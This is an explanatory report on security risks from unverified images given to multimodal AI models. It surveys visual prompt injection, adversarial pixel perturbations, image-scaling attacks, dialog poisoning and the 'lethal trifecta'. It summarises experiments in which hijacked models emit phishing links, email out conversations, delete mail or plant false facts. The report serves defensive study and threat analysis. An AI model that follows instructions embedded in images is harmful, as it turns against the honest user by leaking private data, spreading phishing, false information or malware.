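# Security risks of unverified images given to multimodal AI models: malware, data theft, phishing and false information

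## What an unverified image is and how a model reads it

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, which can include commands to other software. Chat assistants use these models to answer questions about photographs, receipts and charts, and programs that operate a computer for someone use them to read the screen. An unverified image is one whose origin and integrity nobody has checked before a model reads it. Almost any image from a web page or an email is unverified.

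Researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to a picture can make a neural network misread it. The consequences are wider with vision-language models, because people act on their text and software runs their commands. A tampered image is any image that someone has made or altered to steer a model. A person relying on the model may then visit a malicious website, lose private data, or receive malware or false information.

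### From pixels to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), and the model uses these vectors to compute which token is likely to come next. A picture has no words to split into tokens, so the model needs another way to turn it into vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes three components: a visual encoder that turns the picture into vectors, a language model, and a fusion mechanism that lets the language model use those vectors while it produces text.

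*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for one example, the open model Gemma 3. Its encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into square patches 14 pixels wide. This makes 64 patches to a side, or 4,096 in total, each with its own vector. The model averages over neighbouring patches to reduce the number of vectors to 256, then multiplies them by learned numbers to give each the length that the language model requires. The resulting 256 "visual tokens" go into the prompt along with the user's words. Some other models keep the image's vectors outside the prompt and use them through extra layers, but the information from the image still enters the calculation that produces the answer.

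Commercial developers publish less about how their models work internally, but their manuals describe the first steps of image processing. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, Claude models divide images into patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 visual tokens. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches for many of its models. Both companies shrink images that exceed certain limits. For older Claude models, a screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels is reduced to 1,456 by 819, about a seventh of the original pixels.

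Neither company's models receive an image's metadata, the information stored in the file alongside the picture, including any record of who made the image. Anthropic also tells developers that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated. Any check on an image's origin therefore has to happen before the model reads it.

### One sequence for data and instructions

Web developers have dealt with a related problem, SQL injection, since the 1990s. An attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before any outside data arrives, so the database can never interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because inside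 the model "there is only ever 'next token'". In one of the post's examples, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the application. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may treat part of it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to grammar: a parser can tell SQL code from SQL data, but ordinary language has no such division, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

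Developers label the parts of a prompt with markers that show where their instructions, the user's message and the output of other programs begin. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats these markers as useful engineering, but not as a hard security boundary.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) showed that a passage's style can override its label. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal vectors, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. Then they put a whole conversation under the "user" label. The classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text. In 1,000 simulated attempts to make an agent send out private data,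 the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. These experiments used only text, so the percentages may not hold for words inside a picture.

When a person uploads an image, the software includes it in that person's message, even if a stranger made the image. In Anthropic's sample requests, for example, the image and the question both appear under the role "user". *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes how some open models put a marker before and after the visual tokens. The marker identifies the material as an image but doesn't indicate whether the model should follow instructions written in it. Sometimes it should, as when someone photographs a handwritten to-do list and asks the assistant to work through it.

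Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it cannot, for models that process trusted and untrusted content through the same internal calculations. Their argument starts with an ideal observer who looks at one internal vector and guesses whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate this observer can reach is

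error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (both sources produce vectors with identical statistics) to 1 (their vectors never overlap). With a TV of 0.98 the observer still errs once in a hundred guesses, and an attacker is free to look for the cases in which the error occurs. The next step concerns attention, the operation by which these models combine information. Attention adds up vectors from many positions in the prompt, each with a weight, and an untrusted position with any weight above zero contributes to the sum from which the model decides, say, whether to send an email. Lastly, training covers a finite number of examples, while the ways of encoding one and the same content have no end.

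The proof's simplest step, that a word gets the same vector whoever wrote it, does not carry over to images, because visual tokens come from a separate encoder. For vectors deeper in the network, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. The point about attention does apply to any model that puts visual tokens in its prompt. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning against promises of perfect protection built into the model. It does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and it exempts systems in which separate software controls what the model may do.

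### How an image can carry influence

An adversarial perturbation is a computed change to pixel values that alters a model's output and is often hard for people to see. For example, an ordinary-looking photograph could make an assistant answer every question about Paris as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, a falsehood that *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) used as a test case. Images are easier to manipulate this way than text. Carlini and colleagues point out that text tokens are discrete, so an attacker can swap one word for another but cannot change a word slightly. Pixel values can be changed in fine steps, which lets an attacker compute which direction to shift each one.

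Researchers limit the change with a perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the budget is written as a fraction of that range. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 119 to 121 at a budget of 1/255, from 116 to 124 at 4/255, and from 112 to 128 at 8/255. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, with values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of ε requires |x′ − x| ≤ ε for every value. Even small shifts can matter because a colour image of 896 by 896 pixels has about 2.4 million values (red, green and blue for each pixel), and an attacker can choose all the shifts together so that their effects add up.

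The budget is a rough substitute for "a person would not notice", and it fits some attackers badly. Someone who controls a single picture on a web page can change that picture freely but cannot change the rest of the page. Bailey and colleagues tested this situation separately, using square patches on an otherwise unchanged image.

Visual prompt injection requires no computation, only an image containing readable text or interface elements that the model treats as instructions. The CV from the earlier example would qualify if the recruiter's software received it as a scan, because the model would read the applicant's sentence from the image. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts*, from research of that period, that models which usually refused a malicious typed request would obey it when it appeared as words in a picture,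 so safeguards trained on text had not fully carried over to images.

A screenshot may contain a deceptive interface element. For example, a web page can display a picture of a software update notice with a button. A person might notice that the notice scrolls with the page. In a single screenshot, the fake button and a real one are both just pixels, so a model working from the screenshot alone can only use appearance and context to tell them apart.

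Some content appears only after an image is resized. Shrinking an image means computing each new pixel from a group of old ones, and some common methods give certain old pixels far more weight than their neighbours. Bentham's Gaze's *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (2021) reproduces a 2019 example by Xiao and colleagues, in which a picture of sheep turns into a picture of a wolf when software scales it down. The model receives the wolf, which the user never sees. The hidden content can also be text, and Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reports data theft from commercial products using this method. Once the model reads the smaller image, the hidden message works like any other visual prompt injection.

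### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses both terms in its taxonomy of attacks. An attacker may also have the weights of only part of a model, which matters for images because developers often build on visual encoders that anyone can download. Liu and colleagues describe an attack by Shayegani and colleagues that required the encoder's weights but not those of the language model behind it.

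Transfer means that an image prepared against one model also works on another. The weights of the leading commercial models are secret, but if images transfer well, an attacker can prepare one on an open model and use it against a closed product. White-box results are weak evidence about closed products if images transfer badly.

The attack success rate is the share of trials that meet a study's own definition of success, and these definitions differ considerably. In one experiment, Bailey and colleagues required the model's output to match the attacker's chosen sentence exactly, because a web address with a wrong letter does not work. Carlini and colleagues counted an output as toxic if a chosen word occurred anywhere in it. Ye and colleagues, testing data theft by an agent, counted a success only if the agent actually sent the file to an outside server. A rate of 60% under one of these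 definitions cannot be compared with 60% under another. What the rate measures also depends on what counts as a trial. In the exact-match experiment, the trials were 1,000 different user requests, so the rate measures how reliably one image works across requests, not what share of such images work.

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and adjusts to it. Tests without such an attacker can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Ye and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks and human testers succeeded almost every time against models with near-perfect scores on standard injection tests.

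### The honest user and the misuser

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, called a "jailbreak", a malicious user tries to make a model break its developer's rules, for instance to obtain instructions for a weapon. In the second situation, an honest user asks a model to process material from a malicious third party, who wants to turn the model against that user. This report covers the harm to the honest user. NIST's taxonomy also separates the two, and the OECD's summary lists misuse as a separate category from direct and indirect prompt injection (in the indirect kind, the instruction arrives in outside content).

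Jailbreakers and third-party attackers can use the same technique to alter pixels. A jailbreaker writes the question and chooses the picture, may retry many times, and has no reason to hide anything. A third party, by contrast, usually does not know what the user will ask, may get only one chance, and often needs an image that looks harmless to the person who passes it on.

Who supplies the image affects how far the research applies. Of the 14 attack papers that Liu and colleagues tabulated in 2024, ten covered only attacks by a malicious user, three only attacks by a third party, and one both. A high success rate at jailbreaking shows that an image can override a model's training, but not whether a stranger's image could do so during someone else's ordinary task.

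### Where unverified images enter

Users hand over some of these images knowingly, such as a picture saved from a web page, an email attachment or a page from a shared document. Others come in without anyone choosing them. An assistant that summarises a workplace chat channel may read every picture that members post there, and one that browses the web will meet adverts that the user and the site's owner may never have looked at. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists email, files and calendars among the systems through which injected instructions can do damage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds desktop notifications and notes that images, video and audio extend the problem beyond text.

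A screenshot may show the user's document, a colleague's message and a stranger's advert, and the model receives them all as a single grid of patches.

Screenshots matter most for agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act, for example by browsing, sending email or running commands. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands to other software. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the manual for letting Claude operate a desktop, a typical tool call consists of the name "left_click" and a pair of screen coordinates. The developer's program carries out the click, takes a new screenshot and returns it to the model, which makes further calls until it treats the task as finished. No person needs to approve each step. One response may contain several actions, so a model that has misread one screenshot can click, type and press a key before it receives the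 next. Anthropic warns developers that instructions on web pages or in images might override the user's own, and advises them to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions.

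## How a tampered image could lead to malware, data theft, phishing or false information

In a threat analysis, researchers work out what an attacker could achieve, given what the attacker controls and what the target system can do. They can show that one event could lead to another, or that a harm cannot happen because a necessary condition is missing. Researchers need other evidence to establish how often the harm happens, because that depends on how models actually respond, how people set up their software and how many attackers try.

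Much of this work on language models goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which introduced indirect prompt injection, where the attacker's instructions arrive in outside content. Earlier research had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues worked out how each threat on existing computer-security lists could arise this way, and sorted the results into six groups: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service. They noted that an attacker could also hide instructions in an image and built one example, but their other demonstrations used text.

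Later work on images assumes a similar attacker. In both *AVERT* (2026) and *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), an honest user asks a question about an image, and the attacker controls only that image. *AVERT*, which presents a defence, allows for a white-box attacker, while *Repeat-After-Me* assumes a black-box one. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) describes three everyday settings for such an attack: a picture uploaded to a chat assistant whose reply may contain clickable links, a banner on a web page that an agent views in a screenshot, and a stored picture that is repeatedly added to the prompt in later exchanges.

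Chen and colleagues point out that it is easier for a tampered image to push a model's answer in some direction than to make the model produce a tool call. For a tool call, the model has to drop or extend the user's real task and write a command in the right format, with the exact function name and the correct details. One spelling error can make the command fail.

Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on models that combine text, images and sound, group the threats by where they act. At the model level, an attacker makes the model give wrong outputs, learn the wrong things or reveal its training data. At the system level, the attacker exploits the model's connections to other software, to other agents or to stored memory. The paper sorts 42 attacks into the model level and 31 into the system level, where it lists six goals:

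- manipulated behaviour, when an agent acts against its intended purpose
- goal hijacking, when the attacker's objective replaces the user's
- malicious payloads, such as links that an agent is made to visit
- malicious code
- disinformation
- leakage of hidden prompts

Phishing has no entry of its own and would fall under several of these. The distinction between levels is useful for images because one tampered picture can have effects at more than one level. The picture first causes the model to produce the wrong text, and the damage then depends on what people and software do with that text. The four scenarios below run roughly from least to most dependent on the surrounding system.

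### False information

Here the attacker wants the user to believe something untrue or to follow advice that serves the attacker. The model only has to read the image and give an answer the user believes, so the attack can work even if the model has no access to tools or private data.

Schlarmann and Hein (2023) warn in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* that attackers could use altered images to mislead honest users. In one test, they changed the pixels of ordinary photographs to try to make a model produce a caption about severe side effects after a vaccination. They argue that users would probably accept such captions, because the changes are hardly visible and the model is usually reliable. Someone looking at the photograph might still notice that the caption doesn't fit, but a blind person relying on the caption would not.

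A claim about something outside the picture is harder to catch. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes an attacker who alters an attractive photograph, changing each pixel's color values by at most 8 out of 255, and posts it on social media or a stock-photo site. A user downloads it and shows it to an assistant, which captions it correctly and keeps answering normally. When the user raises a topic the attacker chose in advance, such as buying a phone or a car, the assistant gives the planted recommendation. The planted message could also be a stock tip or a political endorsement. By then the user has seen several good answers and has little reason to connect the advice with the earlier photograph. The attack fails unless the user raises the topic while the photograph is still in the conversation.

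In other cases the user never handles the image. Some assistants search a collection of documents and pictures before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker in *Vis-Poison* (2026) can add images to such a collection. For each target question, the attacker prepares one image and a wrong answer. The attack works only if the search returns that image and the model gives the wrong answer or one with the same meaning. The attacker also prefers an image that looks natural, in case the system checks for forgeries. Sun and colleagues had noted that attacks on stored material mostly targeted text, so *Vis-Poison* extends a known threat to pictures.

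Greshake and colleagues add that models state false claims confidently and may even run further searches for evidence to support a planted claim. They expect the risk to be greatest when claims are hard to check, for example because the sources are long or in a language the user cannot read.

The attack fails if the user checks the model's claim against an independent source. Restricting what the model can do helps little, because false information can cause harm without the model taking any action. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline for limiting what agents can do, says that it does not protect against misinformation in an agent's response. It classes such misinformation among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, which seems doubtful when the user is asking about a drug dose or a pension.

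### Phishing

In phishing, an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to obtain passwords, payment details or money. An attacker using a tampered image would try to make a chat assistant include a link to a fake login page in its reply, or ask for the password directly. The model needs no special access, but for the link to work, it has to reproduce the web address exactly, and the user has to open the page and enter their details.

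Users' trust in an AI assistant can make an attacker's task much easier. Greshake and colleagues suggest that people who have learned to distrust unexpected emails may be less cautious about a search assistant's answers, because they have no experience of being cheated by one. In a test on Microsoft's Bing Chat, they planted instructions on a web page for the assistant to convince users that they had won a gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. The assistant added a time limit to hurry users along, although the instructions did not specify how to persuade them. It could also hide a web address behind ordinary link text, as any web page can.

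The link would look like any other link in the assistant's answers. The user could spot many fakes by checking the address, and the browser may block a site that others have already reported. The attack would also fail if the user went to the company's site without using the link.

An AI agent can leave the user fewer chances to notice phishing. If it can fill in forms and has the user's passwords, it could enter them on a fake page while the user is doing something else. An agent with access to email can also send deceptive messages in the user's name. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hijacked assistant that writes to the victim's contacts from the victim's account and in the victim's style. The people deceived may then be colleagues who have never used the assistant or seen the image. Developers can require the user's approval before an agent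 submits a form or sends a message, but Meta warns that users may confirm such requests blindly.

### Data theft and the lethal trifecta

Both Meta and Brodt and colleagues build their accounts of data theft on an idea from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison lists three features that together let an attacker steal data through a model:

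- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate outward

An assistant that handles expense claims might read the user's mailbox, look at pictures of receipts that other people send, and reply by email. Each of these features is ordinary and useful, but a tampered receipt could lead the assistant to search the mailbox for confidential information and include it in a reply to the attacker. This attack would not work if the assistant lacked any one of the three features.

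Bailey and colleagues based their experiments on a hypothetical assistant with the same three features. Because the assistant acts through tool calls, whoever controls the model's text also controls the assistant's actions. In their data-theft scenario, the image makes the model write a command that emails the user's conversation to the attacker. The attacker must get the user to load the image, perhaps by putting it on a web page that the assistant is helping the user browse.

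An attacker may be able to obtain private data even when the assistant has no access to files or email, because people share private details in conversation. Greshake and colleagues instructed Bing Chat to find out a user's real name, without specifying any tactics. The imagined target was a journalist. In one session the researcher, playing the user, asked about the next day's weather. The assistant answered, then asked about plans, work and pen names. Once it had a name, it offered a link with the name encoded in the address. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker.

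How stolen data gets out is also easy to overlook. Willison notes that a tool can leak data by sending a request to another service, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. For instance, when a chat window displays a picture from the web, it requests the picture from an address, and that address can contain stolen text. The server that receives the request then has a record of that text. The user might see a small picture, or nothing unusual.

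Willison wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the cases reported against their products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Blocking every route can be difficult. In July 2026, Willison described an example that involved web pages rather than images. Anthropic had restricted Claude's tool for opening web pages so that Claude could not visit an address it had built from private data. But Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul set up a site with a separate link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following those links. Anthropic has since removed Claude's ability to follow links from pages it has opened this way.

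Meta's guideline adapts the trifecta. It limits an agent working without human supervision to at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted inputs, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to "change state or communicate externally". Changing state covers actions such as deleting a file or making a purchase, so the guideline addresses more than theft. Willison (2025) objected, in a note added to *New prompt injection papers*, that an agent with only untrusted inputs and the power to change state can still do harm, even though Meta's diagram marks that pair as safe. An attacker who wants to run malware on someone's computer, for example, does not need the agent to have read anything private.

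### Malware

The attacker wants to run harmful software on the user's device or in an account that the user's agent operates. One way is to have the assistant recommend a download, so that the user follows the link and installs the program. The model's role here is similar to its role in phishing. Greshake and colleagues consider a malicious link among an answer's ordinary suggestions for further reading more dangerous than an open attempt at persuasion, because it looks so natural. The user may still see a download prompt or a warning from the operating system, and can stop there.

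The other way is through an agent that can download files and run commands. The image has to make the agent produce working tool calls, often several in a row, with the exactness that Chen and colleagues describe. If the agent works unattended, the user may notice nothing. The attack fails if the model ignores the instruction, the agent cannot run programs, or security software blocks the file. An agent confined to an isolated machine could still run the program, but the damage would be limited to that machine.

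Brodt and colleagues compare such attacks to conventional malware and divide them into seven stages:

1. The attacker's instructions enter the prompt.
2. The instructions overcome the model's training to refuse harmful requests.
3. The model explores what data and tools are available.
4. The instructions are saved somewhere, such as the assistant's long-term memory, so that they survive the session.
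5. The assistant starts to fetch new orders from the attacker.
6. The attack spreads to other users, agents or programs.
7. The attacker's final goal is carried out.

An attack can skip the stage of overcoming the model's refusals if it requests an action the model would perform anyway, such as downloading a file, which is routine in many tasks. The severity of the attack depends on the application's permissions. Running the attacker's code is considered the most serious outcome because that code can then install ransomware or other programs that run without the model.

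Their paper also lists 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Only one has an image as its entry point, a 2023 demonstration in which hidden text only manipulated the model's answer. Five ended with the attacker's code running, and the list gives their entry points as web pages, messages or code. The list therefore provides little evidence that an image can lead to malware. It may understate the role of images, however, because two of the five cases involved Claude's computer-use agent, which reads web pages as screenshots. The list is also a selection of prominent cases, so its proportions don't show how common each kind of attack is.

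### How the conditions multiply

All four scenarios are chains in which every condition must hold. If N is the number of times that models read a tampered image, the expected number of harmful outcomes is

harmful outcomes = N × s × h × p × u

where s is the share of readings by a susceptible model, h the share of those in which the image hijacks the model, p the share of the hijacked readings in which the model has the permission that the attack needs, and u the share of the remainder in which nobody and nothing stops the action.

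These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose models read a tampered image 10,000 times. A susceptible model does 20% of those readings (2,000), and the image hijacks the model in 30% of these (600). The model has the permissions the attack needs in 25% of the hijacked readings (150), and nothing stops the attack in half of those (75).

| Invented case | Susceptible model | Hijacked | Has permission | Harmful outcome |
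|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2,000 | 600 | 150 | 75 |
| Hijack rate halved to 15% | 2,000 | 300 | 75 | 37.5 on average |
| Permission removed | 2,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

A hijack rate of 30% thus leads to harm in 0.75% of readings, or 7,500 per million. That may still affect many people because, as Brodt and colleagues point out, a single poisoned resource can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

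Halving the hijack rate halves the harm, while removing the permission prevents all harm from attacks that depend on it. Even without the permission, the model is still hijacked in 600 readings, and in each it could give a false answer or a phishing link. This is one reason to treat permission limits, which a later section examines, separately from efforts to make models harder to fool.

The result also depends on what counts as hijacked. Liu and Lao compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models. Each pair had one answer to a clean image and one to the same image after an attack with a budget of 16/255. By their automatic measure, the attack disturbed 66.4% of the answers, but only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's chosen message, and two contained the message itself. In the invented example, setting h to 66.4% would give 166 harmful outcomes, and setting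 it to 0.756% would give about two. The smaller figure applies to an attacker who needs a particular link to appear.

Taking one percentage from each of four studies would not fill in the formula correctly either, because each share applies only to the readings that remain after the previous step, and the conditions may be related. For example, agents with broad permissions might run on newer models that are harder to hijack, which would make the true number lower than the product of the separate averages. If people who grant broad permissions also supervise their agents less, the true number would be higher.

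Sun and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion about permissions with a different formula, borrowed from the theory of communication over noisy channels:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

In the channel formula, C is the greatest rate at which an attacker can force a system into unauthorised behaviour, B is the actions and data flows that the system permits, and S/N (where N now means noise) is the strength of the attacker's signal relative to noise. Using invented values again, an S/N of 1,023 gives a logarithm of 10, and an S/N of 511 gives 9. Halving the attacker's signal therefore reduces C by only a tenth, whereas halving B reduces it by half. The paper presents this as a theorem but describes its use of the channel formula as an "interpretive abstraction", so the result depends on how well that analogy holds. In the worked example, making a model half as easy to hijack prevents half the harm,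 while in the channel formula a similar improvement achieves much less against a strong attacker. Under both, the harm falls to zero when the system does not permit the action.

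## Experiments on models whose weights are open

The invented example above assumed that a tampered image hijacks a susceptible model 30% of the times the model reads it. In 2023 and 2024, several research groups measured how often this happens on models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the concern about tampered images comes from these experiments, which gave the attacker a large advantage because the researchers usually prepared each image on the same model that the victim would use.

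Later studies tested whether the results hold for current models. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), Schlarmann and Hein attacked newer open models. Chen and colleagues computed pixel changes on open models and tried them against GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes worked in at most 10% of trials. The next section covers tests on commercial models.

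### Chosen captions for ordinary photographs

In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein tested attacks on OpenFlamingo, an open model that writes captions for photographs and answers questions about them. They picked a target sentence and, for each photograph, computed pixel changes that made the model more likely to produce that sentence. They counted an attack as successful if the whole sentence appeared in the caption.

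With the target "Please reset your password", the attack succeeded on 51.66% of photographs at a budget of 1/255 and on all of them at 4/255. With the longer false sentence about vaccination, it succeeded on 4% and 83.8% at the same budgets. In these "zero-shot" tests, the model received no captioned pictures as examples. When the model received four examples and the attacker could alter those pictures too, the attack with the password sentence succeeded 86% of the time at 1/255. When the attacker altered only the photograph and not the examples, it succeeded 53.2% of the time, about the same as with no examples.

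An attacker who only wants a wrong answer has an easier task. With changes to the image limited to 1/255, the model gave a photograph of elephants a caption about a kitten. A standard score that compares the model's captions with ones people wrote fell from 84 to 9.6 at this limit. At 4/255 it fell to 1.7, below the score of about 3 that human captions would get if shuffled at random among the photographs. On one set of questions about pictures, the model's accuracy dropped from 35% to 2% at 1/255.

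Every captioning test used the same short prompt, which the attacker knew in advance. This setup is closer to software that captions every picture on a website with one built-in prompt than to a chat, where people ask whatever they want.

### One image for every request

Bailey and colleagues built this uncertainty into their definition of an attack. They use the term "image hijack" for an image that makes a model follow a behaviour of the attacker's choice, whatever the user types. In symbols, the attacker wants an image x̂ such that

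M(x̂, ctx) ≈ B(ctx) for every ctx in C

Here ctx is the text the model receives with the image, and C is the set of texts for which the image should work. M(x̂, ctx) is the model's output. B is the target behaviour, a rule that assigns the attacker's preferred output to each text. The sign is ≈ because the outputs are lists of scores for each possible next token, and the attacker only needs these to be close to the target.

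The researchers chose a different B for each kind of harm to an honest user:

- For a malicious link, B(ctx) is always the same sentence, which tells the user to download a guide from a harmful website.
- For data theft, B(ctx) is a command that emails ctx itself to the attacker, so the output has to change with whatever the user wrote.
- For a false fact, B(ctx) = M(I, p + ctx), where I is an ordinary image and p is a typed statement of the falsehood placed before the user's text. The tampered image should have the same effect as typing p.

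Under the last rule, the attacker does not have to write false answers to thousands of possible questions, because the model's own outputs for the typed statement serve as the target.

Bailey and colleagues tested these attacks on LLaVA, an open model that joins a visual encoder called CLIP to a 13-billion-parameter chat model from Meta's Llama 2 family. They searched for an image that worked across a large public collection of instructions, then tested the link and data-theft images on 1,000 instructions not used in the search. They tested the false fact on a separate set of 20 questions.

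| Budget | Malicious link | User's text in an email command | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| 64/255 | not reported | not reported | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The success rate for data theft falls from 80% to 73% when the budget doubles from 4/255 to 8/255. Every image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the search at the larger budget missed at least one more effective image. Each percentage in the table therefore describes the image that one search found, and a more effective one may exist.

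### Malicious links and planted messages

The link attack never succeeds when each pixel can change by at most 2/255, but it succeeds in 94% of tests at 4/255, a change to the image that is still hard to see. An output counted as a success only if it matched the target sentence exactly. For comparison, the strongest text-based attack of the time, which adds computed tokens to the user's message, produced the sentence in only 13.5% of tests.

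In tests with square patches, a patch covering 7% of the picture worked 95% of the time if it always appeared in the same place. When its position varied, the patch had to cover about half the picture to reach 98%. The second result is more relevant to something like an advert, since an advertiser rarely controls exactly where it appears on someone's screen.

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes "dialog poisoning", an attack in which an image influences later replies as well as the first. The image makes the model's first reply contain an instruction chosen by the attacker. Chat software usually gives the model the whole conversation again at each turn, including its earlier replies, so the model reads that instruction at the next turn and may follow it. In one example, LLaVA talked like a pirate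 for the rest of the chat. In another, it kept mentioning cows while still answering questions about the picture.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also made an image that caused another open model, PandaGPT, to produce a phishing message when the user asked for a description. They accurately call their examples "initial proofs of concept". They reported no success rates, set no limit on how much the pixels could change, and began every image conversation with the same question. In dialog poisoning, the user can also read the planted instruction in the model's first reply.

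Two simpler methods had no effect on either model. One was to write the instruction in the picture as ordinary text. The other was an attempt to give the picture the same internal vectors as a typed instruction, which failed because the image encoder and the part of the model that handles words come from different systems and produce different kinds of vectors. Bailey and colleagues had the same difficulty in informal tests, so their false-fact attack copies the typed statement's effect on the output instead of its vectors. How well readable text works depends heavily on the model, since Chen and colleagues had far more success with it than with computed pixel changes on the commercial models of 2026.

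Some of the same researchers later tested a less conspicuous attack in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Their images were meant to make the model answer the user's question properly while adding content chosen by the attacker. At a perturbation budget of 32/255, the attacker's web address appeared in 22% to 31% of cases across three open models, and a promotion for a cryptocurrency investment appeared in 33% to 51%. When the researchers typed the same requests as text, the models complied less often, including the web address in only 1% to 11% of cases.

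The rates are much lower than the 94% for Bailey and colleagues' fixed sentence, and the budget is eight times as large. But ChatGPT, used as a judge, rated about 95% of the answers as relevant to the question and the picture. A useful answer with an extra link at the end is more like the phishing scenario Greshake and colleagues described, and a user has less reason to distrust it.

### Commands that leak or delete data

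In the data-theft attack, Bailey and colleagues counted a success only if the command was in a form a program could read and the message body contained the user's full text. Their images succeeded in 80% of tests at 4/255 and 96% at 32/255. To check that this did not depend on one photograph, they repeated the attack at 32/255 with five randomly chosen pictures and different wording around the user's text, and the success rate averaged 90%.

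Small patches were much less effective at leaking the user's text. The fixed patch covering 7% of the picture produced the malicious link in 95% of tests but leaked the text in only 4%. A fixed patch had to cover about a fifth of the picture to leak the text in 92% of tests. When the patch's position varied, even one covering about 80% of the picture succeeded only 36% of the time.

No emails were sent in these tests because the researchers scored only the model's text output. That output contained only the command, so a user would have received no answer to their question.

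In *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples* (2023), Fu, Wang and colleagues tried to fix that weakness. They designed images to make the model give a normal answer followed by a tool call. In many products the user would see only the answer, because the software removes the tool call from the text and executes it. They attacked one open model, LLaMA Adapter, with three pictures and five goals, using command formats from real products of the time. The table gives the range of results across the three pictures, counting only commands that were correct in every detail.

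| Attacker's goal | Questions about the picture | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all email | 90–98% | 55–78% |
| Send a short greeting by email | 92–100% | 58–69% |
| Email a deceptive link to a mailing list | 0–100% | 0–56% |
| Book a flight | 0–44% | 0–9% |
| Leak the conversation through a web address | 0–10% | 0–8% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of about 98%. This fits the simplest goals when the user asks about the picture, but even deleting email becomes much less reliable when the user asks about something else. The hardest goal was to copy the conversation into a web address with the required encoding, the same kind of leak as the picture request described earlier. The best picture worked in 10% of tests.

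Bailey and colleagues were much more successful at leaking the user's text than Fu and colleagues. Their command only had to contain the text as the user had typed it, whereas Fu and colleagues required the text to be encoded and a sensible answer to come before the command. The two studies also used different models, so their success rates do not show how much each difference mattered.

An incorrect command can still harm the user, even if the attacker gains little from it. In the mailing-list attack, one picture made the model write a command in the correct format in 86% of tests about the picture, but never with exactly the right contents. Software would still have executed these commands, and the user's account might then have sent a garbled message or written to the wrong address.

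For each picture and goal, the researchers made three attempts and reported the best. An attacker would also keep the best image, so this is a reasonable measure of the threat, but it overstates how well a typical attempt works. Some attempts were almost perfect, while others that differed only in their random starting point failed completely.

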